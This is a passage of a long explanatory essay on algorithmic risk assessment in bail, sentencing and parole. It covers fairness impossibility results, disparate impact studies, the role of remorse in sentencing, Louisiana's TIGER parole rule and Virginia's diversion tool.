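| Low risk, reoffend | 20 | 80 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 180 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500 = 64% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 500 = 4% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

Among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than six times as likely to be labeled high risk as those in group B. Yet in both groups, a person labeled high risk has a 60% chance of reoffending, and the disparity can arise even if the tool has no data on group membership.

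Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If $p$ is the base rate and PPV is the share of high-risk people who reoffend, the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) must satisfy

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, even if COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. That accounts for much of ProPublica's finding. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cutoff preferred by some critics, who had blamed the finding on ProPublica's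 low cutoff for "high risk".

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores of any kind. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. The core of the argument is short. Let $y$ be the average score of a group's reoffenders and $x$ the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

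$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the left side is too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. So $x$ and $y$ can both match across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, in which case $y$ is 1, $x$ is 0 and the fraction on the left is undefined. In the example, $x$ and $y$ are 0.42 and 0.58 for group A, and 0.15 and 0.40 for group B.

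Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human estimates of risk too, so replacing the tool with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the problem.

A court could settle for equalising only one kind of error, such as false negatives. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated tool can do this, but that it does no better than an existing tool with some of its predictions randomized. A defendant might reasonably object to a score that depended on chance.

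How much the unequal errors matter depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk offenders long sentences and the rest short ones. If those sentences were three years and one year, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about 13 months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If a high score instead brought a text reminder or a free ride to court, a false positive would do little harm. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* argues that reformers should look for ways to use algorithms without running into this conflict.

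### Fairness as a constraint

One way to make an algorithm treat groups equally is to impose a constraint, a condition that its decisions must satisfy whatever the cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out what the best bail rule looks like under such conditions. Detaining someone with risk $p$ of violent crime is worth $p - c$, where $c$ is the cost of a detention measured in violent crimes prevented. With no constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above $c$, whatever their race. They then added three constraints in turn:

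- statistical parity, where the court detains the same share of each group;
- conditional statistical parity, where it detains the same share of each group among people with a similar number of past convictions;
- predictive equality, where each group has the same false positive rate.

The best rule under statistical parity or predictive equality still uses thresholds, but a different one for each group. Under statistical parity, if a rule detains a low-risk person and releases a high-risk person from the same group, swapping them prevents more crime without changing the share of that group detained. Conditional statistical parity needs a separate threshold for each combination of group and conviction history.

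To measure the cost, the researchers trained their own model on 3,377 Broward defendants and required every rule to detain 30% of them.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

But dropping the constraints leaves racial disparities in detention. The unconstrained rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

 

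The 9% figure is rough. The data include only violent crimes that led to an arrest, so biased policing could account for part of it. The figure is also measured against the safest possible rule rather than the Broward judges' actual decisions, and it leaves out any long-term effects of detaining more people from one group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also object to these constraints because error rates and detention rates, as averages over everyone above the threshold, depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the court treats people. If two groups have the same average risk and face the same threshold, the group with more people at the high end will still have more detentions and more false positives. A gap in false positive rates is therefore poor evidence that a court held the groups to different standards.

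A malicious official can discriminate even with calibrated scores and a single threshold. Suppose 20% of people in each race reoffend and the court detains anyone whose risk is scored above 30%. The official carefully scores Black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everybody, yet only Black defendants go to jail. Corbett-Davies (2018) concludes in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that calibration is desirable but guarantees little, and that requiring equal error rates can hurt the groups it was meant to protect.

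### Fairness as part of the payoff

The alternative is to train the most accurate model available and consider fairness only when deciding how a court or college should use its predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue for this approach in *Algorithmic Fairness*. In their college admissions data, giving the model variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

Suppose a court deciding bail would accept four needless detentions to avoid one harmful release, so its threshold for detention is a 20% risk. It then decides that needless detention is twice as bad for members of a group that has suffered a lot of it. It would now accept only two such detentions for that group, so the group's threshold rises to 33%, while the risk scores stay the same.

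In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result. A planner who controls both the model and the decisions should train the same model whether or not they care about equity, because throwing away information can't help someone who is free to choose how to use it. This holds even when the label is biased, because the planner has beliefs about how the label relates to the real outcome and can correct for the bias. In the earlier example, a model that predicted arrests more accurately led to worse detentions because the court applied a threshold directly to predicted arrests, without correcting for the bias.

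In practice the two approaches can lead to the same decisions. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied every decision rule that can't be made fairer without becoming less useful to the decision-maker, or more useful without becoming less fair. For a wide range of fairness measures, including partial fairness, all of these rules apply group-specific thresholds to the predicted probability, however the algorithm is built. In one example, a model trained under a fairness constraint ended up using group-specific thresholds without access to the group variable. They also found that some fairness measures can require a perverse rule, which in bail could mean releasing the riskier members of a group and detaining the safer ones.

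So the choice is mostly about who sets the trade-off and how openly. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who value a constraint for its own sake, as a moral rule, from those who see it as a rough guide to good outcomes. Someone who thinks equal error rates are morally required will not give them up because of a 7% increase in crime, just as most people wouldn't convict the innocent to deter others. A constraint also spares lawmakers from saying how much crime they would accept for more equality, although any constraint they choose implies an answer.

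For anyone who cares about outcomes, the payoff approach seems better because it makes the trade-off visible and lets people argue about it. But it requires a builder who shares society's aims. Where that is doubtful, Rambachan and colleagues would require full disclosure of the data, training procedure and decision rule instead of restricting the model's inputs. They also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, but question whether this is true of sentencing, where society may care about more than reoffending.

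### Disparate impact in New York

Comparing error rates is harder in bail than in the Broward exercise, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues got around this problem in their study of New York judges. The judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. They attribute 4.2 points of that gap, or 62%, to disparate impact, meaning a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

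The term comes from US discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work, which made it illegal whatever the employer intended.

Once the researchers have estimated each group's average risk from the more lenient judges, they can calculate how often a judge releases people who would miss court or get arrested, and how often the judge releases people who wouldn't. Suppose 35% of a group would miss court or get arrested if released. A judge releases 70% of the group, and 25% of those released miss court or get arrested. These people make up 17.5% of the group, so the judge released half of the 35% who would. The other released people make up 52.5% of the group, so the judge released 81% of the 65% who wouldn't. Arnold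 and colleagues calculate both release rates for each race, find the racial gap in each rate, and average the two gaps, weighting each gap by how common that type of person is.

They found some disparate impact in the decisions of 87% of judges. It was greater among stricter judges and those who saw a smaller share of Black defendants. In a simulation, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced the average disparate impact by 36%, and quotas for all judges nearly eliminated it.

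This measure is closely related to ProPublica's, so the impossibility results apply to it. If groups A and B were the same size and the court detained everyone labelled high-risk, the calibrated tool in the worked example would have a disparate impact of 48 percentage points. So the New York result alone doesn't show that judges were prejudiced. Arnold and colleagues intend the measure to count disparities from any source, including the accurate use of group differences in risk.

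Algorithms do no better by this standard. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a machine-learning model on New York data without giving it race, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same rate as the judges. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounts for 77% of the total gap between white and Black defendants in its recommendations. A simpler regression model gave similar results. The 8 points are nearly double the 4.2 they found for judges, though 4.2 is their most conservative estimate.

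*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traces the problem to the inputs and proposes a correction. Suppose that, among people who would behave the same way if released, Black defendants have 0.3 more past convictions on average, perhaps because of biased policing. A tool that adds 5 points per conviction would then give them an average of 1.5 extra points despite the same behavior. The correction subtracts 0.3 from each Black defendant's count, adjusts every other input in a similar way, and retrains the model on the adjusted data. The researchers use the quasi-random assignment of judges to estimate the adjustments needed for all defendants, including those whom judges detained.

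A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected model removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, by 12.1%. The accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes of detained people, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap then slightly reduced accuracy, so the result is not quite the rare "free lunch" that Arnold and colleagues call it, though a court might happily accept so small a loss.

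Because the base rates differ, scores that satisfy this standard generally can't also be calibrated within each race, so a judge could no longer assume that the same score means the same risk for everyone. The correction's legal position is also unclear. A conventional tool may be open to challenge for its disparate impact, and the corrected one for using race explicitly.

### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

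Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, now thinks most of this debate is about the wrong question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates. It would still be debatable whether a state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed yet. Defendants might still have no real way to understand or challenge their scores, and communities with many people in jail would still bear the wider harm.

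Narayanan emphasizes procedure. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. Such systems have often relied on flawed data and given people no way to appeal. Narayanan argues that agencies have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide explanations and appeals, partly because the latter require staff and automation was supposed to save money.

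Narayanan's other main point is that fairness is a property of the whole system of decisions, of which the algorithm is only one part. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, though the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the scores would not have shown. Within a county, the two groups saw similar increases in release.

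This is a good argument against certifying a tool as fair because its error rates are equal, but a weaker one against measuring disparities. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a useful warning sign, as long as nobody treats equality as a target. Much of the criticism also does not apply to the study of New York judges, because it measures who actually went home, not what a tool recommended.

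The objection is strongest on where to set the threshold. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents saw even short jail stays as so harmful that, according to Stevenson and Mayson, no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a court could equalise its error rates and still jail people it should release.

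## Can a model take account of remorse and desert?

Remorse is harder to measure than false positives, which researchers can count even if they disagree about which errors matter. A predictive model could use remorse only as evidence about something else, such as whether the offender will commit another crime. Courts have several reasons for giving remorseful offenders shorter sentences, and only one of them concerns future crime. Prediction is even less suited to assessing desert, because no later event can show what punishment an offence deserved.

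### What remorse does in law

US federal courts give a fixed reduction for accepting responsibility. The federal guidelines assign each offence a level, which is combined with the offender's criminal history to give a range of months in prison. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, a defendant who "clearly demonstrates acceptance of responsibility" gets 2 levels off. If the level was 16 or higher before that reduction, the prosecutor can ask for 1 more level off for a defendant who pleaded guilty early enough to save the government from preparing for trial.

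For someone with little or no criminal record, a 3-level reduction from level 26 lowers the sentencing range from 63–78 months to 46–57, a cut of about 27%. A 2-level reduction from level 15 lowers it from 18–24 months to 12–18.

The judge looks mainly at whether the defendant admitted the crime truthfully, surrendered promptly, repaid the victim before conviction, or started treatment. A defendant who pleads guilty and truthfully admits the crime usually gets the reduction. One who denies the facts at trial and expresses remorse only after conviction is not supposed to get it, even if the remorse is sincere.

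As a result, nearly every defendant gets the reduction. The commission's *Acceptance of Responsibility Reductions by Type of Crime* covers 61,245 cases from fiscal year 2025. Judges took off 3 levels in 60.4% of them, 2 levels in 35.7%, and none in 3.9%. In murder cases, the share with no reduction was 26.6%.

A fact that is the same for 96% of people is almost useless for prediction. Suppose 60% of those refused the reduction reoffend, compared with 40% of everyone else. Despite this large difference, a tool that used only whether someone was refused the reduction would have an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

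The commission's *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments*, published in December 2025, would have rewarded change more directly by adding a separate reduction for efforts at rehabilitation after the offence. The commission did not adopt this proposal in April 2026, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

In England and Wales, remorse counts separately from a guilty plea. The Sentencing Council's *M3A Remorse* (2019), last revised in 2024, tells courts to reduce a sentence only if they are satisfied that the remorse is genuine, and warns that claiming to be sorry may not be enough. It doesn't say how large the reduction should be. In a borderline case, remorse can make the difference between prison and a community sentence.

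The Council also tells courts never to treat a lack of remorse as an aggravating factor. Canada has broadly the same rule. Ruggeberg, in *Remorselessness*, explains that the rule protects the right to a full defence, since people who deny a crime can hardly apologise for it. Canadian courts allow exceptions in unusual cases, but haven't settled which ones.

A model trained on past sentences can't tell whether judges follow this rule. Let $R$ be 1 if the offender shows remorse and 0 otherwise, let $a$ be the sentence without remorse, and let $d$ be the reduction. Then

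$$a - dR = (a-d) + d(1-R).$$

The left side describes a discount for remorse and the right side describes a penalty for lacking it, but they give the same sentence in every case. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether the offence itself deserves $a$ or $a-d$. Almost everyone in the federal courts gets the reduction, so it looks a lot like a penalty for the few who don't.

Parole boards often ask about "insight", meaning whether prisoners understand why they committed the crime and what harm it did. Louisiana's parole statute directs the board to consider a prisoner's "conduct, employment, and attitude in prison".

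### Why count it?

One reason to punish a remorseful offender less is that he deserves less punishment. On this view, an offender expresses contempt for the victim by committing the crime, and withdraws it by feeling remorse. Some add that an offender tormented by guilt has already suffered part of the punishment. The obvious objection is that if desert depends only on the harm done and the offender's intentions at the time, later feelings can't reduce it.

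The argument works better for people who see punishment partly as a way of communicating blame, since a remorseful offender has already understood the message. But this doesn't justify the federal rule, because an offender can withdraw contempt by apologizing after trial as well as by apologizing earlier. The rule makes more sense as a reward for saving the court's time.

Another reason to consider remorse is that it may show that a basically decent person acted out of character. This reason seems weaker, because courts are supposed to punish people for what they did, and it isn't clear why character should matter unless it affects blame for the act or the chance of reoffending. English courts also consider good character separately, so they could easily count it twice.

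The last reason to count remorse is that remorseful people may be less likely to reoffend. Ruggeberg lists rehabilitative potential among the reasons Canadian courts count remorse. A model that predicts reoffending could use remorse only for this purpose.

Whether remorse predicts reoffending is hard to test. Judges would have to rate remorse consistently, and researchers would then have to compare people with similar records. But judges give lighter sentences to people they rate as remorseful, and a lighter sentence might itself affect reoffending. Defendants who know that the rating matters also have a reason to fake remorse.

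In Louisiana, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to crime or prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences, according to state figures cited by ProPublica. Parole boards consider attitude, so the lower rate could mean that they are good at recognizing people who have changed. But the boards also saw criminal records and risk scores, and parolees had supervision after release, so the gap is very weak evidence about remorse itself.

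There are also good reasons to expect a weak relationship between remorse and reoffending. Revolving Doors, a charity that works with people caught in cycles of crisis and crime, asked some of its members about remorse. One pointed out that people can be truly sorry and still reoffend because of addiction or mental illness.

Even if remorse did predict reoffending, a risk model would capture only part of its value to a judge. In the earlier payoff formula, preventing a reoffence is worth 10. If remorse lowers an offender's risk from 40% to 35%, and the value of deserved punishment from 3 to 2, the payoff from prison falls from 7 to 5.5. Risk accounts for only 0.5 of that fall, so even a perfect forecast would miss the other 1, which comes from deserved punishment. It would also miss any comfort that an apology gives the victim, which is one of the Sentencing Council's reasons for keeping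 remorse in its guidelines.

### Can judges recognise it?

All of this assumes that a judge can tell who is remorseful. The Sentencing Council faced this difficulty when it tried to improve its guidance. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire had advised it to tell courts that learning disabilities, communication difficulties and cultural differences can affect how remorseful someone appears. The Council's *Miscellaneous amendments, response to consultation* (2024) sets out the replies it received.

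The researchers Ian Belton and Mandeep Dhami told the Council that judges already have a very difficult task in deciding whether a stranger is sincere without being able to question that person in detail. People are poor at spotting deception from nonverbal cues, especially in someone from a different culture. Belton and Dhami thought asking judges to allow for their own misreadings would make the task harder still.

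A woman who had been sentenced said the court accused her of showing no remorse when she was in shock and could hardly feel anything. Courts can also see remorse where there is little or none. Other people with experience of the courts said that some defendants express remorse only to get a lighter sentence, and that some who seem sorry are mostly sorry for themselves. A domestic abuse organisation warned that many abusers are skilled at manipulating professionals.

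These replies show how judges can misread people, but not how often they do. The psychological research that Belton and Dhami cite is better evidence that the problem is widespread.

The most disputed phrase was "cultural differences", which the Council dropped. Judges and magistrates who tested the wording had questioned what it meant, and several respondents worried that it would excuse offenders who felt no remorse. The final list includes nervousness, mental disorder, learning disabilities, immaturity, poor English and the expectation of discrimination. For other differences between groups, it refers judges to their general handbook on equal treatment. This is a reasonable compromise, but a judge who knows that a disability can hide remorse still doesn't know whether the person in court feels any.

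Misreadings would also affect any model trained on judges' findings. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are remorseful. Judges recognise remorse in 70% of the remorseful people in the first group, but in only 40% in the second, where a disability makes feelings harder to read. In both groups, they wrongly find remorse in 20% of the unremorseful people. Overall, they find remorse in 45% of the first group and 30% of the second. A model trained on these findings would predict less remorse in the second group, although the two groups are equally remorseful. Biased arrest records cause the same kind of error in models of reoffending.

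Several respondents wanted courts to require evidence of remorse, such as calling the police, giving first aid or saving up to compensate the victim. A clerk could record such acts, which would help anyone building a model, and requiring such evidence would probably make coached displays of remorse less useful. But paying compensation is easier for people with money, and someone held in jail has few chances to make amends. The Council agreed that remorse will carry most weight when there is evidence of it, but left judges free to recognise it without any.

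None of this helps innocent people who are convicted. They can't truthfully admit the crime and have no reason to feel remorse for it. In the federal example at level 26, an innocent defendant convicted at trial would face a range starting at 63 months, while a guilty one who pleaded early would face a range starting at 46. A parole board may see continued denial as a lack of insight. A model would have the same problem, because a wrongful conviction looks like any other in the data.

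### Could a language model do better?

Unlike a points table, a language model can use the text of an apology. It could also search a long case file for acts that suggest remorse, such as an early confession or a payment to the victim, and a lawyer could check each one against the file. This seems like a sensible use, as long as the file is reasonably complete.

Judging sincerity is much harder, because training a model to do it would require examples of apologies known to be sincere or insincere. Courts have only judges' opinions, so the model would learn which apologies persuade judges. Belton and Dhami note that written apologies are common in the Crown Court, which hears serious cases in England and Wales, and that judges may disagree about their value.

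Language models could also make these letters less informative. Suppose half of all defendants are remorseful, and that 80% of the remorseful and 20% of the rest can write a convincing letter. A judge who reads a convincing letter should then be 80% confident that the writer is remorseful. If writing software raises those shares to 90% and 70%, the judge should be only 56% confident.

A court could also ask a language model to recommend a whole sentence. The recommendation might well change when the file includes an apology. A researcher could measure how much weight the model gives to the apology by submitting pairs of cases that differ in nothing else. But this test wouldn't show whether the weight is right, because that depends on which reasons for counting remorse the court accepts.

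### When risk and blame point in opposite directions

If remorse matters at all, it usually lowers both risk and blame, but many other facts raise one and lower the other.

| Fact | Likely effect on predicted risk | Likely effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| The offender is very young | higher | lower |
| The offender is addicted to drugs | higher | often lower |
| The offender grew up poor and left school early | higher | lower, on some views |
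| The offence was a murder committed decades ago | often lower | very high |

The Public Safety Assessment's extra points for people under 23 make sense in a forecast, because young people are arrested more often. But most people think a 17-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled that states can't make life without parole mandatory for juveniles. If a court used a risk score to set the length of a sentence, youth would count against the offender, even though it is a reason to think they deserve less punishment.

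Someone convicted of murder may deserve a long sentence but pose little risk of reoffending. Louisiana State University's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes its researchers' study of 15 years of releases from the state's prisons, carried out while they were building a risk tool called TIGER. None of the second-degree murderers released had returned to prison. They had typically served very long sentences, and the state had chosen to release them, so this doesn't mean that murderers in general are safe. But a system based only on risk might have freed many of them years earlier, while continuing to hold drug users who kept reoffending.

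Limiting retributivism is a theory of punishment that tries to give both considerations a place. The legal scholar Norval Morris, who developed it in the 1970s, thought that desert is too imprecise to pick out a single correct sentence, but can rule out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. Within those bounds, a court may consider risk and other practical aims. If $g(r)$ is the sentence that risk $r$ alone would suggest, and the offence deserves between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, a simple version of the rule is

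$$s = \min\{s_{\max},\ \max\{s_{\min},\ g(r)\}\}.$$

Suppose an offence deserves two to four years. If a sentence based on risk alone would be three years, the court imposes three. If it would be six years, the court imposes four, and if it would be six months, the court imposes two years.

Under this rule, the effect of remorse depends on why it counts. If remorse reduces desert, it lowers both bounds, perhaps to eighteen months and three and a half years. If it is only a sign of lower risk, it changes $g(r)$ but cannot bring the sentence below two years.

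This is probably the most practical way to use a risk score in sentencing, because it doesn't require the model to measure desert. But someone still has to set the bounds, which can't be derived from data. If lawmakers set them very wide, say from one year to twenty, risk could almost entirely determine the sentence.

### Louisiana's parole rule

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His parole hearing was set for September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, ProPublica reported in April 2025.

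The reason was a law that took effect on 1 August 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists its conditions for parole. The board members hearing the case must agree unanimously, and the prisoner must have:

- no major disciplinary offence in the past 36 months;
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them;
- any drug or alcohol treatment that applies;
- a literacy, education or job skills programme, or a high school equivalency certificate;
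- a low-risk rating from an approved risk assessment tool.

The text of *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) indicates that the old law already made a low-risk rating one of the conditions for granting parole by a majority vote. A unanimous panel could still release someone with a higher rating, but the new law removed that option. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024, so the risk rule mainly affects people who were already in prison.

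TIGER has some predictive value. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 100,000 released prisoners and put its accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the tool it replaced. About 42% to 47% of released prisoners were returning within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 53% to 58% of the time.

But the tool relies mostly on the past. Its factors include work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. A violation for drinking and staying out after curfew, related to a 1994 conviction, still counted against Alexander. According to ProPublica, nothing prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves in prison affects the score.

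Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's developers, told ProPublica that it was meant to identify the people who most needed counselling, treatment and job training. But the university's own 2021 account presented the score as a guide to deciding who should get parole, and the board had used it that way since 2018. In 2024, a moderate or high score became an absolute bar to parole.

Louisiana's law does consider prisoners' efforts, since it requires classes, treatment and good behaviour, so ProPublica overstates slightly when it calls the score the "sole" measure of eligibility. But no amount of remorse or progress can make up for a bad score under this law, whereas in a payoff function enough of either could outweigh a moderately high risk.

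The board could previously release people despite their scores, as it did with Alonzo Allen. Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, and had broken parole twice. At a hearing in 2021, the prison warden praised his work on his addictions and said that he had kept taking classes even when they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously for release. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and hadn't violated his parole. His case shows that the board had relevant information that the score left out, though it doesn't prove the score wrong, because many people rated a moderate risk will do well.

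State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the rule, argued that hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. That would be a good reason for some kind of filter, but the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

A supporter could also appeal to limiting retributivism, since nobody stays in prison beyond the sentence that a judge imposed. This defence depends on that sentence being no longer than the offender deserved. Judges in Louisiana, however, had typically assumed that prisoners would get out early. A judge who thought an offender deserved about ten years might have imposed twenty, expecting parole to shorten the sentence. Several legal scholars also told ProPublica that the law may violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishments retroactively.

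About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica first reported on the rule, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores.

The wider fall in parole has several causes. In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people. In his first two years, it held 714 hearings and paroled 185. At the old rate of 48%, those 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Roughly three-quarters of the drop therefore came from holding fewer hearings, and the rest from refusing parole to a larger share of the people who got one. The risk rule and the stricter disciplinary rule both reduced the number of hearings, and an earlier reform had already released many of the people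 with easier cases.

The higher refusal rate is more surprising, because a pool restricted to low-risk prisoners should be easier to parole. The unanimity rule and Landry's five appointees to the seven-member board probably explain much of it. Tyrone Charles, who had spent three decades in prison for armed robbery, apologised at his hearing to his victim, the police and his family. One of the three board members at the hearing voted no, which was enough to keep him in prison.

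The parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, as amended through 2025, still requires both the low-risk rating and the unanimous vote. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a summary of the state's 2026 legislative session by a group that helps released prisoners, describes only modest reforms. One gives people with conditional parole up to 24 months, instead of nine, to finish required programmes before release. That could help prisoners already rated low risk, but not Alexander.

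## What do judges do with scores that leave out some of their aims?

Louisiana's parole rule is unusual in letting a score settle the matter. In most courts the tool only makes a recommendation, and the judge is free to override it. Suppose a tool puts a 20-year-old thief's chance of reoffending at 45% and recommends jail, but the judge chooses probation. There are three possible reasons:

- **Private information:** the judge has learned something that the tool doesn't know, such as a firm job offer, and the true risk is 25%.
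- **Error:** the judge thinks the risk is 25% because the young man is polite and well dressed, but 45% was right.
- **Another aim:** the judge accepts the 45% figure, but thinks that a 20-year-old deserves less punishment.

A judge may override a tool's advice because of private information, an error or another aim, and the court file looks the same in all three cases. Later outcomes can help a little in telling them apart. If private information lies behind most overrides, the people judges spare against the tool's advice should reoffend less than others with the same score. If they don't, the cause could be error or another aim, and we can't tell which from the outcomes.

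A judge might also rank defendants by risk in the same order as the tool but have a different threshold for detention. This is a mild form of having another aim, and researchers can allow for it by comparing the judge with the tool at the same release rate.

### Virginia's tick box

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds for them, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk assessment tool to choose whom to divert, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

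The tool covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and who would go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. It predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years. If someone scores below a cutoff, the judge receives a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked, but can ignore the recommendation. The alternative is usually probation, though someone facing prison might get a shorter jail term instead.

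Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether judges paid any attention to the tick given to people who score below a cutoff. They used regression discontinuity, which compares people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups are almost the same except for the tick, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to it. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

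The recommendations mattered, but judges didn't follow them closely. They diverted only 44% of the people with a tick, and they also diverted 16% of those without one.

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used a second method, difference in differences. They took the change in outcomes among eligible people after July 2002 and subtracted the change among people whose cases the tool didn't cover:

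$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{eligible, after}} - Y_{\text{eligible, before}}) - (Y_{\text{other, after}} - Y_{\text{other, before}}).$$

The second bracket stands for what would have happened anyway. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had before 2002.

Neither the share of eligible people sent to jail or prison nor the average sentence changed. But sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted risk. They rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges treated an empty box as a reason to be severe.

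Reoffending didn't fall, although moving punishment from low-risk to high-risk people should at least have reduced it. The 2019 paper estimated a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version puts the rise at 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

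### Why reoffending didn't fall

People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and still 6 points less likely after seven years. The data therefore don't support the idea that prison makes people more likely to offend after they get out, which would cancel the benefit of locking up riskier people.

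A second possibility is that the tool predicts poorly. It does, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs and got only 0.591. They suggest that the people the tool covers are hard to rank because they are so similar, having all committed fairly minor nonviolent offences. A judge who ignored the tool therefore lost little information, though it did have some predictive value. Among people who weren't locked up, the tenth it rated riskiest reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth it rated safest.

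The third possibility is that judges had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence to see which recommendations judges departed from. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to be diverted, whether or not the box was ticked. In the later appendix, people under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older people with the same score and guideline sentence. Sentences were also about 12% shorter for women and about 7% shorter for unemployed people.

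Private information probably does not explain this. The researchers' own risk score, which used more of the records, did not help predict which recommendations judges would ignore, and controlling for it barely changed the measured leniency towards the young. This only rules out information in the records. Judges may also have seen reassuring signs in court, but if those signs had been accurate, reoffending should have fallen, and it did not.

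Error is harder to rule out. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more past spells in jail or prison add only 9. So if a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same score, the 20-year-old will tend to have a lighter record, and a judge who looked at the record but forgot about age would seem to favour the young. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence, which depends partly on their record, removes some of this problem, but probably not all. A judge might also expect a young offender to grow out of crime sooner than most do.

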